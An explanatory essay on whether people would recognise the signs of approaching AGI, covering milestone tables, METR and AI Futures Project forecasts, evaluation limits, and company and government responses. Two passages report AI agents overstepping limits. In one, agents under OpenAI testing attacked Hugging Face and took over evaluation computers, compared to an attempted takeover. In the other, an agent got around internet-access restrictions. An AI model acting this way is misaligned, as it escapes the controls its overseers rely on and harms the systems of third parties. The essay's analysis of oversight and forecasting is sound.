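| AI learns a video game in about as many attempts as a person (a reader of Baumann's post) | Yes, for one kind of puzzle game, in September 2026 | People disagree, partly over the harness |
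| AI holds a substantive conversation on a rich topic (Etzioni, 2020) | Yes, since about the release of ChatGPT in 2022 | Probably: AI researchers' central date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2059 to 2047 within a year |
| Cars drive themselves as well as people do (Etzioni, 2020) | Partly: driverless taxis work in some cities | Few people treat it as a sign of AGI |
| AI formulates its own learning problems (Etzioni, 2020) | Partly: AI carries out some research, but people still set the priorities | Forecasters who expect automated research soon do |

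All six have occurred at least in part, and people often gave them less weight afterwards. This looks like the endless argument that Yudkowsky predicted, but some of the doubts were justified. In 2017, he asked whether AlphaGo was a sign that AGI would arrive within ten years. By March 2026, ten years after AlphaGo's win, AGI had not arrived by most definitions, so anyone who had treated the win as a definite alarm would have been too early.

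### What each route would look like beforehand

If AGI comes from steady improvement, Christiano's argument about weaker systems implies that people will see AI take on longer and longer jobs. If the length of job that AI can do doubles every four months, going from jobs that take a 40-hour week to jobs that take a 2,000-hour working year requires about 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years. At twice that pace, it takes about 11 months.

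There could be much less warning if artificial general intelligence depends on a missing idea. Byrnes expects a new method to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years at most, and a small team could spend that time working in private. Outsiders might notice an unexplained improvement in learning from few examples, or a simulation of the cortex that learns as the real one does, but they might also see nothing unusual until the system was finished.

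The first signs of automated AI research would appear inside AI companies. Their models would improve faster than growth in staff and computing power could explain, and researchers would rely on AI for ideas as well as code. METR may have found an early case of this at Anthropic.

The AI Futures Project's calculations suggest that such a speedup could come anywhere from three months to about a year and a half before AI takes over AI research. Lifland and colleagues selected the runs of their main model in which the use of AI makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Their simpler methods give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The February date also moves later if they assume that the speedup was 1.2 in May 2026, because AI's contribution would then have been growing less steeply than in most of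 the selected runs.

### Why people might miss the signs

AI systems can approach the maximum score on a test before people agree on what the scores mean. With one harness, GPT-6 Astra nearly reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3 within six months of its release, so even a far better system could hardly score higher under the same conditions. METR has a similar problem with its longest tasks.

The strongest models also appear inside companies first. If AI could take over research three months after its effect becomes measurable, and a company waited three months before releasing a model or publishing its data, outsiders would get no warning. The company's staff would have the warning, but they have commercial reasons to interpret it optimistically or keep it quiet.

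Outside evaluators see only what companies choose to show them. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compares such arrangements to bank examinations. Mother Jones considers them far less independent than bank examinations. METR disclosed that a co-author of its report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw from the work. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

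Data from different companies can support different conclusions. About two weeks after METR's report, OpenAI published more detailed data on its own research, which showed only a small increase in the pace of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. Anthropic may really have sped up more than OpenAI, or the measurements may differ in ways that outsiders can't check. People can easily dismiss a warning sign that appears at one company but barely shows up at another.

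### How forecasts have turned out

People who follow AI closely might recognise signs that others miss, but their record is mixed. They have often expected success on well-defined tasks to come later than it did. Irpan recalls that Rémi Coulom, who had written a strong Go program, estimated that superhuman Go was about ten years away. AlphaGo proved it possible two years later. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also underestimated how quickly time horizons would grow in 2026.

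Forecasts of practical use have more often been too optimistic. Self-driving cars took longer than their supporters expected, and by Naam's measure the original *AI 2027* scenario greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could do. But Lifland and colleagues find that the same scenario's forecast of how much AI would speed up research was about five months too slow.

The AI Futures Project's revisions in 2026 show how hard it is even for specialists to see a change coming. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had moved their dates only slightly earlier and that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

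Twelve weeks later, Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from around 2030 to 2027. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, a speedup of at least 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance. The group responded by looking for faults in the model. But a result that is so unlikely under a careful model is also a reason to doubt the measurement, especially when outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind it.

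In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers' central date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier in every round since 2016. If people used all the available evidence, nobody could predict the direction of their next revision, because their current forecast would already include any change they could foresee. Four rounds are too few to prove a bias, but they suggest that researchers have been slow to respond to signs of progress.

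### Do signs lead to action?

In 2026, companies responded faster to incidents than to forecasts. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computers running their evaluation. Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and weren't trying to take full control.

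OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. After another agent got around restrictions on internet access in September, the company paused training of its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses show that a company can stop when something goes wrong. But OpenAI set its own terms, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In the blog post *2027*, therandomarchivist reports that OpenAI rated the new model "High" for its ability to improve AI. If so, reaching one of the company's own warning levels didn't prevent the release, although that level may only require stronger precautions.

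Governments have mostly responded with proposals and voluntary agreements. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create an agency to oversee AI. After Wang's post, Common Dreams reported new calls in Congress for a pause, but no new law. Critics noticed that Wang hadn't promised that Meta would slow down. An industry leader gives up little by issuing a warning, though it may make it easier for others to speak.

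Officials moved faster on a narrower threat. In early December, *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described joint statements by three US government bodies and eight technology companies about recent advances in breaking encryption. The agencies and companies urged a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Mowshowitz connects the danger with AI, though he says the details aren't yet clear. Officials could name a specific threat and recommend an existing remedy, which is much harder to do for AGI.

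Warning signs would be more useful if companies decided in advance what they will trigger. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed using the perplexity of new models to pace development and has called on other companies to publish their models' perplexity. For instance, companies could agree that any model below a certain perplexity must pass outside security tests before they train a better one. They would need to measure perplexity on the same test data, and outsiders would have to check the results.

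When METR's findings came close to the level at which Anthropic had promised extra precautions, it was unclear whether the promise covered all recent progress or only AI's contribution to it. A better rule would specify who measures progress, which causes of it count, and what happens if the evidence is unclear.

Christiano wants developers to slow down now, before the signs are conclusive, so that they have the security and management needed to stop later. Slowing down would make people wait longer for useful AI, perhaps unnecessarily if AGI is still decades away. Mowshowitz argues that a sound plan has to work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

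People can agree on a plan before they agree on when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil don't consider the difference between their probabilities huge, and that both think either probability is high enough for society to need a serious plan.
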